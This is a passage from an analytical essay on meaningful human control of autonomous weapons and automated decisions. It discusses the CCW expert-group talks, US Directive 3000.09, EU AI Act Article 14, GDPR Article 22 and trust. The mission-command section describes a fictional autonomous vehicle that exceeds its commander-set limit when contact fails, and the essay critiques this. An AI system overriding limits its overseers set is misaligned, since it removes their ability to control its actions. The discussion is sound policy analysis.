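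Some critics of autonomous weapons agree with him about this. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) call a complete bar on autonomy in targeting "denied autonomy" and find it too strict. They point out that systems that intercept projectiles repeat a few fixed actions in predictable surroundings with very few civilians, while people watch and can shut them down quickly. Amoroso's earlier *The Ethical and Legal Case Against Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2017) allowed full autonomy for some defensive weapons directed at objects. One can therefore oppose most weapons that nobody can stop and still define control in a way that allows some of them to qualify.

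### Why the particular attack matters

The opposing case is partly legal. Human Rights Watch argues that weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires case-by-case analysis, which the law has traditionally judged by what a reasonable commander would do. It can also be hard to tell who is a lawful target. A soldier trying to surrender may show it only through his tone of voice or movements, which other people tend to understand because they can identify with him.

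Human Rights Watch also argues on moral grounds that a decision to kill requires empathy and "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. Empathy can hold someone back from killing only if that person decides whom to target and when to fire. A commander who sets limits in advance exercises judgement about a kind of target in a kind of place, without considering the particular people the weapon will kill.

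Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss an arrangement like Wood's under the name "boxed autonomy". People fix the target type, the period and the borders, and the weapon operates alone inside that box. They think this suits many planned attacks on targets that commanders have already located, but works badly for targets that turn up unexpectedly, because nobody can foresee at launch who will be near them. Their example is the Harpy NG, a loitering munition that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. It can patrol for several hours, and the conditions that justified the launch may no longer hold if civilians enter the box or the enemy deliberately does something unexpected. They argue that a human is then still needed as a fail-safe during the mission.

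The Hague Convention of 1907 on sea mines, which Human Rights Watch cites as a precedent for human control, bears on both positions. It banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". The states that agreed to this accepted a short period without control, so a time limit can make a weapon acceptable. But under the treaty's wording, the hour begins when the person loses control, so the time limit is not treated as a form of control.

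### Two hours over a ten-kilometre square

Suppose an officer launches a loitering munition at four in the morning over a square of farmland, ten kilometres on each side. It will search for two hours and then shut down, and nobody can recall it. It dives on the first object that has the radar profile of a tank and sounds like a heavy engine, and it cannot tell a tank from a large tractor. A drone survey of the whole square, which ended at the moment of launch and missed nothing, showed several tanks, no tractors and no people near the tanks.

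Five minutes after launch, the officer can still rule out tractors in the middle of the square, an area of about 44 square kilometres out of 100. A tractor that drives at 20 kilometres an hour covers less than 1.7 kilometres in that time, so one that was outside the square at launch can only have reached a strip along the edge. People on foot will have moved about 400 metres. If the munition dives on something near the centre, the target is almost certainly a tank, probably with no civilians beside it.

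Her knowledge of the square goes out of date. After 15 minutes, a tractor from outside could be anywhere in it. By minute 115, a tractor could have come from 38 kilometres away, and a family on foot could have walked more than nine kilometres. She can no longer tell from the survey what the munition is about to hit or who is standing next to it.

Some of what she knew at minute 5 is still true at minute 115. The munition has the same warhead and sensors, and it is still inside the square. She also knows that farmers in the area rarely work at four in the morning, but it is now 5:55, and some of them may be starting their tractors.

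Wood would presumably answer that she should have set better limits, such as ending the search after 15 minutes, choosing a smaller square or launching at midnight. These would help, but a loitering munition is useful to a military because it can wait for targets that nobody has located yet, and tighter limits make it less useful. Limits set in advance give people the most control when they already know what is in the area, which is also when they least need a weapon that searches.

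In law, as Wood notes, an attack can be a larger concerted effort and not just a single strike, so one judgement at launch might be enough for the whole two hours. The officer would then weigh the expected harm from such a search against its likely military benefit. Her estimate might be right on average over a hundred launches and still be badly wrong about one tank parked beside a farmhouse. Human Rights Watch wants someone to judge the strike on that tank. The two approaches would nearly always give the same result over open sea or empty desert, but they can give different results where civilians live and move around.

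Giving the officer a screen and an abort button would not necessarily solve the problem. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that people who can only override a machine are especially prone to automation bias (accepting its output without enough checking), and that fast weapons can reduce supervision to a formality. They reject a single rule for all weapons and draw on the roboticist Noel Sharkey's scale, which runs from a human selecting the target and starting the attack to a program doing both within goals fixed beforehand. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) later proposed in *Autonomy in weapons systems and its meaningful human control* that the level of control should depend on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works. The stricter forms would apply by default unless states agreed on an exception. This seems the most sensible arrangement for a case like the officer's, because anyone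 who wanted to do without a human during the search would first have to show that the area is predictable enough.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues proposed dropping the word "control" in *Meaningful Human Command* (April 2026). They model their alternative on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the broad method and the result she wants (her "intent"), and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this relationship to machines. Devitt had used the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a more cautious idea, in which people specify in advance what a system may do in various situations, much as patients write directives about their future medical care.

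Their main reasons are practical. An enemy can jam the radio link that constant supervision depends on, and waiting for a human sacrifices the speed that armies want from autonomy. Hepworth and colleagues use "meaningful human control" to mean direct supervision by an operator who can intervene. Wood uses a broader notion and would already count many of their cases as control, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

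They illustrate the idea with a fictional driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle's software offers three routes, and the commander picks the one with moderate cover. She tells it to put concealment before speed, and to notify her with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. The vehicle slows down when it raises too much dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and is within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle messages the commander, but the message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. She approves it afterwards, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

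Hepworth and colleagues regard the detour as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show, but it is harder to accept in a weapon. Wood's argument depends on limits that hold whatever happens after launch, whereas this vehicle went past a limit to serve the commander's wider purpose. A loitering munition that worked the same way might leave its search area to follow a tank because the officer's intent was to destroy tanks. The proposal needs to distinguish limits that a machine may relax when it loses contact from limits that it may never relax, and the borders of the search area surely belong to the second group.

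Mission command gives human subordinates a lot of freedom because they and their commanders trust each other. Hepworth and colleagues agree that mutual trust is impossible with a machine, and replace it with the commander's confidence in a system that experts have tested and certified for the task. This could be enough for an evacuation vehicle on a known type of terrain. It is less reassuring in combat, where Hepworth and colleagues say it may not be possible to predict what the machine will do in every circumstance.

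### Control spread over people and time

Other people besides the officer influence what the munition does. Engineers chose its sensors, testers measured how often it mistook tractors for tanks, and a planner drew the square. Hepworth and colleagues argue that because a chain of human decisions leads up to every deployment, a chain of responsibility is always present. They would hold the whole military unit accountable through its existing rules and command structure. Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) also divides the requirement for meaningful human control into decision-making, technological and operational components.

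This account is more realistic than one of a lone operator with a button. It also allows for people to exercise a lot of control without being present at the strike, since adding one more sensor might save more farmers than any amount of supervision. But a chain of decisions does not guarantee that anyone in it knew enough. If the testers know about the tractors but the planner does not, nobody who understands the danger has any say over where the munition goes. The case of the engineers and the badly briefed safety driver involves the same failure.

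Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human control over weapons should do three jobs: act as a fail-safe against malfunctions and mistaken strikes, ensure that someone is legally responsible, and keep decisions about people's lives with moral agents. The testers and planners in the chain can do part of the first job in advance. The officer can take on legal responsibility, provided the others have told her what she needs to know. Wood and Human Rights Watch disagree about whether her decision to launch also does the third job. But however many people share the work before launch, none of them can act as a fail-safe at minute 115.

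### Which parts of control are left after launch?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that one can plausibly attain and to achieve them reliably. Outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, don't count as goals. The definition has four parts and separates whoever sets the goals from the system that achieves them. The theory is meant to cover everything from thermostats to governments, and it can also be applied to the munition.

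**Goal setting** includes the ability to change or abandon a goal later. The officer set her goal before the launch and cannot change it afterwards. If a ceasefire begins at minute 60, her headquarters can cancel the next launch but not this one.

**The control loop** is a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. It continues after launch, because the munition senses an object, compares it with the profile, and either dives or keeps circling. Chin and colleagues do not require a human inside the loop; a heating system, for example, works without one. But the munition cannot sense whether a family is standing behind the tank. The officer can now intervene only between launches. If she learns of a bad strike, she can choose a different square next time.

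A system has **requisite variety**, a term from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, if it has enough different responses, and enough strength and speed, to deal with whatever its surroundings may do. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, as does a thermostat that is too slow because it reads the temperature once a year. The munition can circle, dive or shut down, but none of these is a suitable response to a crew that climbs out to surrender. Limits set in advance confine the munition to surroundings where it needs fewer responses, such as an area without farms, but they don't give it new ones. This makes duration very important, because the surroundings can become complicated again over time.

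**Goal alignment** means that the goals of a system's parts serve the goals of the whole. The munition's goal is to hit whatever fits the profile, while the officer's is to destroy tanks and spare farmers. The two goals coincide as long as only tanks fit the profile. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company whose instructions to a driver stop making sense when bad weather closes the road. The company can give the driver new instructions, but the officer cannot give the munition new ones once a tractor has entered the square.

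The control loop remains in a limited form, the ability to revise goals is gone, and the other two parts depend on how closely the square still resembles the one in the survey. Chin and colleagues add that someone can have control over one goal but not another. The officer may well have control over whether a tank that crosses the square gets hit, and Wood's case is strong for that goal. By minute 115 she has much less control over whether a farmer gets hit, and there his opponents' case is strong.

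The definition does not specify which goals the officer should have, so, like the callous commander under the tracking condition, she could count as having control by ceasing to care about farmers. But the law of war obliges her to take care to spare civilians whether she wants to or not. Any assessment of her control has to include that goal and cover the whole search.

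## What treaty talks and laws require

No treaty yet specifies how much control the officer must keep over her munition. Governments have argued about this in Geneva for more than a decade, and in September 2026 they agreed on non-binding elements for a future instrument. The US military has its own directive on autonomous weapons. Outside the military, the European Union's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) give people some control over automated decisions about jobs, loans and much else. These texts use similar words for quite different requirements.

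| Text | Who must be in control | Of what | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva expert group's elements (2026) | People in the chain of command | The weapon's use and effects | Not fixed; control may be indirect | Each state, for its own weapons |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | The use of force | Not fixed; the design must allow for it | Senior defence officials |
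| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People assigned by the deployer | A high-risk system's operation and output | While the system is in use | Mostly the provider, then national authorities |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone able to change the decision | A decision about one person | Before the decision, or when that person contests it | Data protection authorities and courts |

### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

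The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) assigned the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, or GGE on LAWS. From 2024 to 2026 the group worked from a draft that delegates called the rolling text, which the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. Campaigners had asked for "meaningful human control", but the draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", or the same words in a slightly different order.

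"Context-appropriate" drops the minimum that "meaningful" set and makes the amount of control depend on the circumstances, so the right amount could sometimes be quite small. In March 2025 the chair asked delegations how small it could be. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, one reading he put to them was that in certain situations people could exercise control more indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. This is roughly Wood's position. Human Rights Watch (2025) repeated its call for meaningful human control and described the new phrase only as a "related concept".

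The phrase looks like a compromise, since it includes part of each side's preferred wording. The United States had long preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its own directive, while many other states wanted human control. Some campaigners saw the new phrase as a loss, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the group's last session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

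The requirement also became weaker in ways unrelated to the adjective. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the draft of November 2024 would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025 the draft no longer included that prohibition. Control was instead "needed" to ensure compliance with the law, and states "should" ensure control. The chair also moved the requirement from the part of the text on existing law to the part on rules specific to autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains. The move made it harder to avoid the old question of whether the text merely spells out a duty that every army already has under the law of war or proposes a new one, which several governments were determined to prevent.

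The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, lists five measures by which states should ensure control:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Those responsible for its use can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
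- The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it deactivates or destroys itself.
- It operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The officer's munition would meet most of these measures. It stays inside its square, looks for tanks, can strike only once and shuts down after two hours. Since self-deactivation is enough, nobody has to be able to recall it. The second measure is harder to judge because the officer's survey goes out of date during the search. Whether the munition meets it depends on what counts as "adequately".

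Under the draft, each state would review the legality of its own weapons, test them and investigate incidents. States could voluntarily share their review practices, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. The draft did not provide for an outside body that could inspect a weapon or ask what limits a commander had set.

### Control over the weapon or over its effects

The group's last session opened on 31 August 2026. That week the chair proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgement", and delegations discussed the change for hours. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records their reasons.

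Israel welcomed the new word order. It argued that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, suggests that people must keep controlling the system while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through the design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Pakistan objected that if only "judgment" follows "human", a reader may conclude that a machine could control itself. It pointed out that people set the area, duration and target profile, and that only people can. The United Kingdom supported the change, and gave Pakistan some reason to worry by calling human mechanisms of control "only one facet" of the controls that may be needed.

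The next, more important sentence of the chair's draft allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that the use would comply with the law. Norway took this to mean that a judgement before activation is always enough. It said that such a judgement is sometimes enough, but that Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires constant care to spare civilians, and therefore a new assessment when circumstances change.

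Pakistan thought the determination could replace control, because a state could decide in good faith that a weapon would comply, and so satisfy the paragraph, regardless of its ability to constrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. For example, the officer with the loitering munition took care when she relied on a survey of the whole square, but she had no capacity to act on new information once the munition was in the air.

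Ireland had proposed that people must retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation of the system. Singapore replied that this seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control. If the law requires a judgement at some point, somebody has to be able to apply the result to the system at that point. Air defence can meet this requirement because one judgement can cover an engagement that lasts a few seconds. Meeting it would be demanding for the officer, because if the law requires her to think again once the farmers may be up, she needs either a radio link or a search that ends before then.

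Israel made the opposite objection to the same sentence, that it might require a human determination for every use. Israel wanted the text to require only that the use "will comply" with the law. Under that wording, nobody would have to make a judgement about any particular attack, provided the outcome was lawful.

The Red Cross (ICRC) took a position between these. It agreed that the law of war does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but said the law does require humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. This was the most useful formula offered that week, because it keeps the link to the individual attack, as Article 36 insisted in 2013, without assuming that a person must be able to steer the weapon. It also lets an investigator ask what the commander expected the attack to do and what she did to limit its effects.

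Delegations also disagreed about whether the practical measures were compulsory. Israel regarded them as tools that a state may use where appropriate, and Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC called them a minimum, since they set no thresholds for area or time and reflect what armies already do. Pakistan said they were not a menu from which states could choose at their convenience. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which the chair had dropped, considering it part of the broader "scale of operation". Norway argued that if a weapon may strike only a set number of times before someone reauthorises it, its results stay closer to what the commander intended.

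### The elements agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus at a meeting on 4 September that ran past midnight. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, includes the chair's summary of the report the following week to the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference. The report contains descriptions of the weapons it covers and of how people exercise control over them, and a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". It also contains measures on responsibility and measures against risk at various stages of a weapon's life. Italy noted that people may exercise the control directly or indirectly.

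The requirement applies to any system that fits the description of the weapons. A United Nations transcript records the chair saying on the last afternoon that whether a system fits depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished attacks whose planners have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, from attacks whose planners name a category and let the system choose within it. A weapon can still fit the description when planners name a category, so the requirement covers the officer's munition, which attacks the first thing in the square that looks and sounds like a tank.

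Much of the detail disappeared before adoption. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final version omits any reference to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch adds that the scope narrowed from all international law to humanitarian law alone. The chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", seems slightly broader, and Norway had said that a similar American proposal would also cover human rights law where it applies in war.

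The loss of the predictability and reliability requirements is probably the most serious for control. In its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called such requirements essential to meaningful human control, because a commander can't anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. The adopted text still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A strict reading of this requirement could recover much of what was lost, but a state that prefers a looser reading can point out that negotiators removed the stricter words.

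The ICRC had also asked for two additions: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule that would have limited the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. To illustrate the danger, it described a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A tank seldom changes status in that way, so a judgement made at launch stays valid for longer.

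Some governments think they accepted little. Türkiye joined the consensus on the recorded understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It also understands the word "must" to reflect only obligations that a state already has. Other governments regretted how little was left. Panama regretted the absence of some measures on applying human judgement and control in practice, and Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

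### A mandate without a promise of law

By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single determined opponent can still block negotiations.

Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control an important element in complying with the law, but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves. This accepts the principle but leaves no way to check it, because each government would judge its own methods.

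The United States was more positive about the report. Its delegate praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as "critical advances in our collective thinking", and asked for several more years to work out how existing rules apply, with specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges of practice. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in March both countries had opposed new binding instruments, arguing that existing laws suffice. Before the last session, Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) had suggested that opponents of a treaty might still share an interest in agreeing on the elements, which proved correct.

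Austria replied that another mandate only for discussion would not solve the outstanding issues. South Africa and Switzerland also wanted negotiations, though Switzerland could accept a mix of binding and political commitments. India preferred to keep deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technologies. Shortly before the Review Conference in November, Human Rights Watch (2026) and two partner organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

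The conference closed early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the expert group. During 2027 and 2028, the group will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, it will recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The UN Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and, according to Anews, reminded governments that in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate.

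States have thus agreed that people must be in control, but not on how much control they must have. For at least the next two years, an officer will find the details in her own country's rules.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States sets out those rules in Directive 3000.09, which the defence department issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "control" does not appear in that requirement. American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level differs between weapons, missions and even functions of the same weapon.

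The directive allows autonomous weapons to select and engage targets by themselves if their design lets people exercise the right amount of judgement, which people may do when they decide to launch the weapon. This standard is so loose that both Wood's careful commander and a hurried one who draws the square too large could meet it.

Other parts of the directive are more specific. The system must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further human input before continuing. This rule would keep the loitering munition from leaving its square to pursue a tank. The department must also test its weapons under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts.

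Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Some categories are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in an urgent military need. The CCW elements contain no equivalent check apart from a state's own legal review. But officials review a type of weapon before anyone has chosen where to use it. Whether an officer exercised appropriate judgement in a particular attack is a matter for her superiors and military law.

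A supplier can add its own limits by contract. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, did not allow the defence department to use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but in February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule them out permanently. In response, the department designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged this in court.

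The dispute concerned terms of sale, and no law required the limit on weapons that Anthropic defended. Such a limit can be stricter than the directive and can apply years before any treaty. But it binds only the two parties, and a customer who dislikes it can look for another supplier. It also doesn't cover how officers should control the weapons the department may still use.

### The five abilities in Article 14

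The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, which include programs that screen job applicants, mark exams, assess creditworthiness or help decide asylum claims. Under Article 14, the provider (the organisation that develops the system) must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

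The article describes what a supervisor needs more precisely than any of the weapons texts do. It lists five abilities that the system must give her, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The case of Herbert, the manager who rejected April on the advice of a biased hiring program, is a good test of them.

The first is to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation for anomalies and unexpected performance. The Act also requires instructions for use that describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups. Herbert should be able to read about the bias there if the provider has tested for it. Otherwise, he will probably not discover it by looking at applicants one at a time.

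The second is to remain aware of automation bias. A warning in the manual or on the screen might count towards this. But supervisors can be aware of the bias without resisting it, and the article does not require anyone to show that they resist it.

Herbert must also be able to interpret the output correctly. Suppose the program gives April 62 out of 100. He needs to know whether this is the probability that she would do the job well, her rank among the applicants, or a measure of how closely she resembles people the firm hired before. The third would give him a reason to be suspicious.

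The fourth ability is to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Cigna's doctors had this authority on paper. It is of little use to Herbert if the program shows him only the twenty applicants it ranks highest, because he will never see April's rejection and so cannot reverse it. A firm that wanted to give him real authority would show him at least some of the applicants the program ranked low.

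Finally, the person overseeing the system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. This is easy for a hiring program, since stopping it causes a delay at worst. It is much harder for a system that manages a water supply, where stopping may be dangerous. Because the law requires a "safe state", the designer is responsible for solving that problem.

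The provider has to make these abilities possible. The deployer, which uses the system, has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This division is sensible because the provider knows the system and the deployer knows the staff. But neither the article nor the deployer's duties set a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of cases a day. If Herbert's firm gave him a well-designed screen and good training but only 1.2 seconds per applicant, an inspector would have to rely on general words like "effectively" and "support" to argue that something was wrong.

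In most areas, the provider assesses its own system and documents the oversight measures. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documents later, but they would find it easier to confirm that an override button exists than that anyone is in a position to use it well. Experiments are needed to test whether supervisors can do what the article expects of them. Johann Laux, among others, has proposed institutions for cases where they can't.

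Remote biometric identification, such as picking a suspect's face out of a crowd, has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If police cameras match a man in a station to a wanted burglar, one officer's check is not enough to justify stopping him. The system's logs must identify the people who verified the result, so an inspector can ask them what they compared.

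This wording is the easiest of all to check because it specifies how many people must act, what they must do and when they must do it by. Two people can still make the same mistake, especially if the second knows what the first concluded or if both trust the software. The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can do the most harm in those fields.

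None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amending law, known as the Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, most of the legal requirements for human control come from the older data protection law.

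### Decisions "based solely" on automation

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job application would normally qualify.

An organisation may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. These rights serve the purpose that Davidovic calls democratic engagement.

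A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" under every automated decision and claiming that a human had made it. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they finished in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If a European insurer worked as the reporters say Cigna did, its doctors would have the authority and competence, but they would not have considered the data, because they never opened the file. In law, the decision would still be solely automated.

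A company can also split the decision between two organisations. In Germany, SCHUFA calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts, and sells them to banks. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

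The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court had found that a bank almost always refuses a consumer loan when the score is too low. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's step counted, SCHUFA would not have to justify an automated decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how it was calculated.

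Under the ruling, a bank employee's involvement does not make a decision human if he nearly always does what the score indicates. It would also be useful to ask whether an officer nearly always follows software that recommends targets, although the GDPR does not govern warfare. The ruling puts the duty on the organisation that knows how the score came about, which is often better placed to explain or correct the score than the clerk who reads it.

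The Court did not define "strongly". A bank that follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 presumably qualifies, but one that follows it in 80 may have read every file and agreed with most of the scores. A data protection authority can't tell from the percentage alone whether a clerk was inattentive or was attentive and working with a good model. It would also need to know how long the clerk spent on each case, what other information he had, and what he wrote down in the 20 cases where he disagreed.

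## How distrust can limit a technology's power

Data protection law can give a bank clerk the authority to overrule a credit score, and his employer can give him the time to do it. But he will check the score carefully only if he thinks it may be wrong. In *A Leap of Faith*, Braun, Bleher and Hummel (2021) make the more general claim that distrust lets people do without a technology if they wish, limit its power and "exercise meaningful human control".

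Braun and colleagues were responding to the idea that AI should be trustworthy, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission had promoted. They think both its supporters and its critics misunderstand trust. In their view, people grant trust through leaps of faith, so it stays fragile, and formulas are a poor way to promote it.

Their claim that distrust enables people to control a technology does not imply that distrust is enough on its own or that control requires it. The claim raises the questions of what power a technology has and how a mere attitude could constrain it.

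### Trust, reliance and distrust

Philosophers usually explain trust by contrasting it with reliance. Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will work. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, recalls a well-known example from Annette Baier. The people of Königsberg supposedly planned part of their day around Immanuel Kant's walk, which he took at the same time every afternoon. If Kant had stayed at home one day, some of them might have been late, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them.

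Trust seems to involve more than reliance, but philosophers disagree about what else it involves. Baier thought that when we trust people, we rely on their goodwill towards us. Katherine Hawley thought that we rely on them to meet a commitment. A program that reads X-rays has no goodwill and makes no commitments, so on either account a doctor can rely on it but cannot trust it.

Other accounts of trust allow that people can trust machines. According to Nickel, to trust someone or something is to give it discretion over a thing one values and to expect it to do what it ought to do. A doctor who lets a diagnostic tool judge her patients' scans trusts the tool in this sense, although she will blame its designers if it fails. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò describe a simple kind of trust, in which one relies on something without gathering further information about what it can do. For Nguyen, to trust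 something is to rely on it without questioning it, and one can trust even a rope in this way.

Distrust is more than the absence of trust. A doctor who has never heard of a program neither trusts nor distrusts it. If she distrusts it, she questions whether it will work as it should. Viehoff describes several forms distrust can take. She may refuse to rely on the program, or, if she has no better alternative, rely on it and keep checking it. Someone who cannot check it, perhaps because other people hold the power, will often just feel anxious, which gives them no control.

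If only persons can be trusted, then presumably only persons can be distrusted, and talk of distrusting a machine is confused. Those who hold this view also worry about the practical effects of talk of trusting AI. Viehoff quotes Ryan's warning that it may deceive people about what AI can do and obscure the responsibility of the companies that make it. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, add that it encourages people to think of AI as human. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a study of a decision-support tool for childbirth, accepts that only moral agents can be trustworthy, but suggests that people who call a technology trustworthy may be referring indirectly to the people and processes behind it.

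Viehoff finds neither definition clearly better, provided everyone understands and uses the same one. He does think critics of the wider definition have overlooked a drawback of their own view, which makes it harder to express distrust of a machine. That is a fair point, but the link between distrust and control holds under either definition. Even if the doctor can only rely on her diagnostic tool, not trust or distrust it, she still has to decide how much to leave to it and how often to check it. Those decisions affect her control whatever we call her attitude.

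### Whose power?

If a hospital sends patients home whenever an X-ray-reading tool marks their scans as clear, the tool's output determines who gets treatment. The tool has power only in this limited sense, since it doesn't want anything. The company that makes it and the hospital that uses it have power in the ordinary sense, because they can change what happens to patients and may have their own reasons for doing so.

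In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) examines the power of these organisations. Maas distinguishes the "shapers" of an AI system, who develop and deploy it, from the "affected", who include its end-users and wider society. The analysis draws on republican political theory, which calls living under someone else's uncontrolled power domination. A slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still dominated, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Republicans therefore think that freedom requires the absence of domination, not just the absence of interference.

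Maas identifies three sources of domination through AI. Shapers make decisions that affect other people. Technical limitations, such as the difficulty of seeing why a system produced a given output, leave gaps in accountability. The structure of society gives shapers more power and makes it harder for others to challenge them.

A hospital could have all of these problems. The maker of an X-ray tool decides how many missed tumours to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. A patient whose tumour the tool misses may never find out why, and she may have nobody to complain to and no other hospital nearby. Maas's earlier article, *Machine learning and power relations*, traces this kind of power to dependence. People who need the system to achieve their own goals, as the patient does to get a diagnosis, depend on those who develop and use it.

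The domination would remain even if the tool never missed a tumour, because its maker could change the settings in the next update. Patients would be safe only as long as the maker and the hospital chose to keep them safe.

It therefore matters whom or what people distrust. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust*, a qualitative study of how people reason about trust in such systems, notes that "trustworthy" can describe technology that works, an operator who is morally responsible, or even a company's success in calming public fears. A radiologist who distrusts the device can read the scans again herself. If she distrusts the maker, rereading this week's scans will not help much, and the hospital would do better to insist on a contract that lets it test every update before use.

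### From distrust to control

Braun and colleagues' claim would follow from four premises:

1. To trust a system with a task is to give it discretion and to supervise it less.
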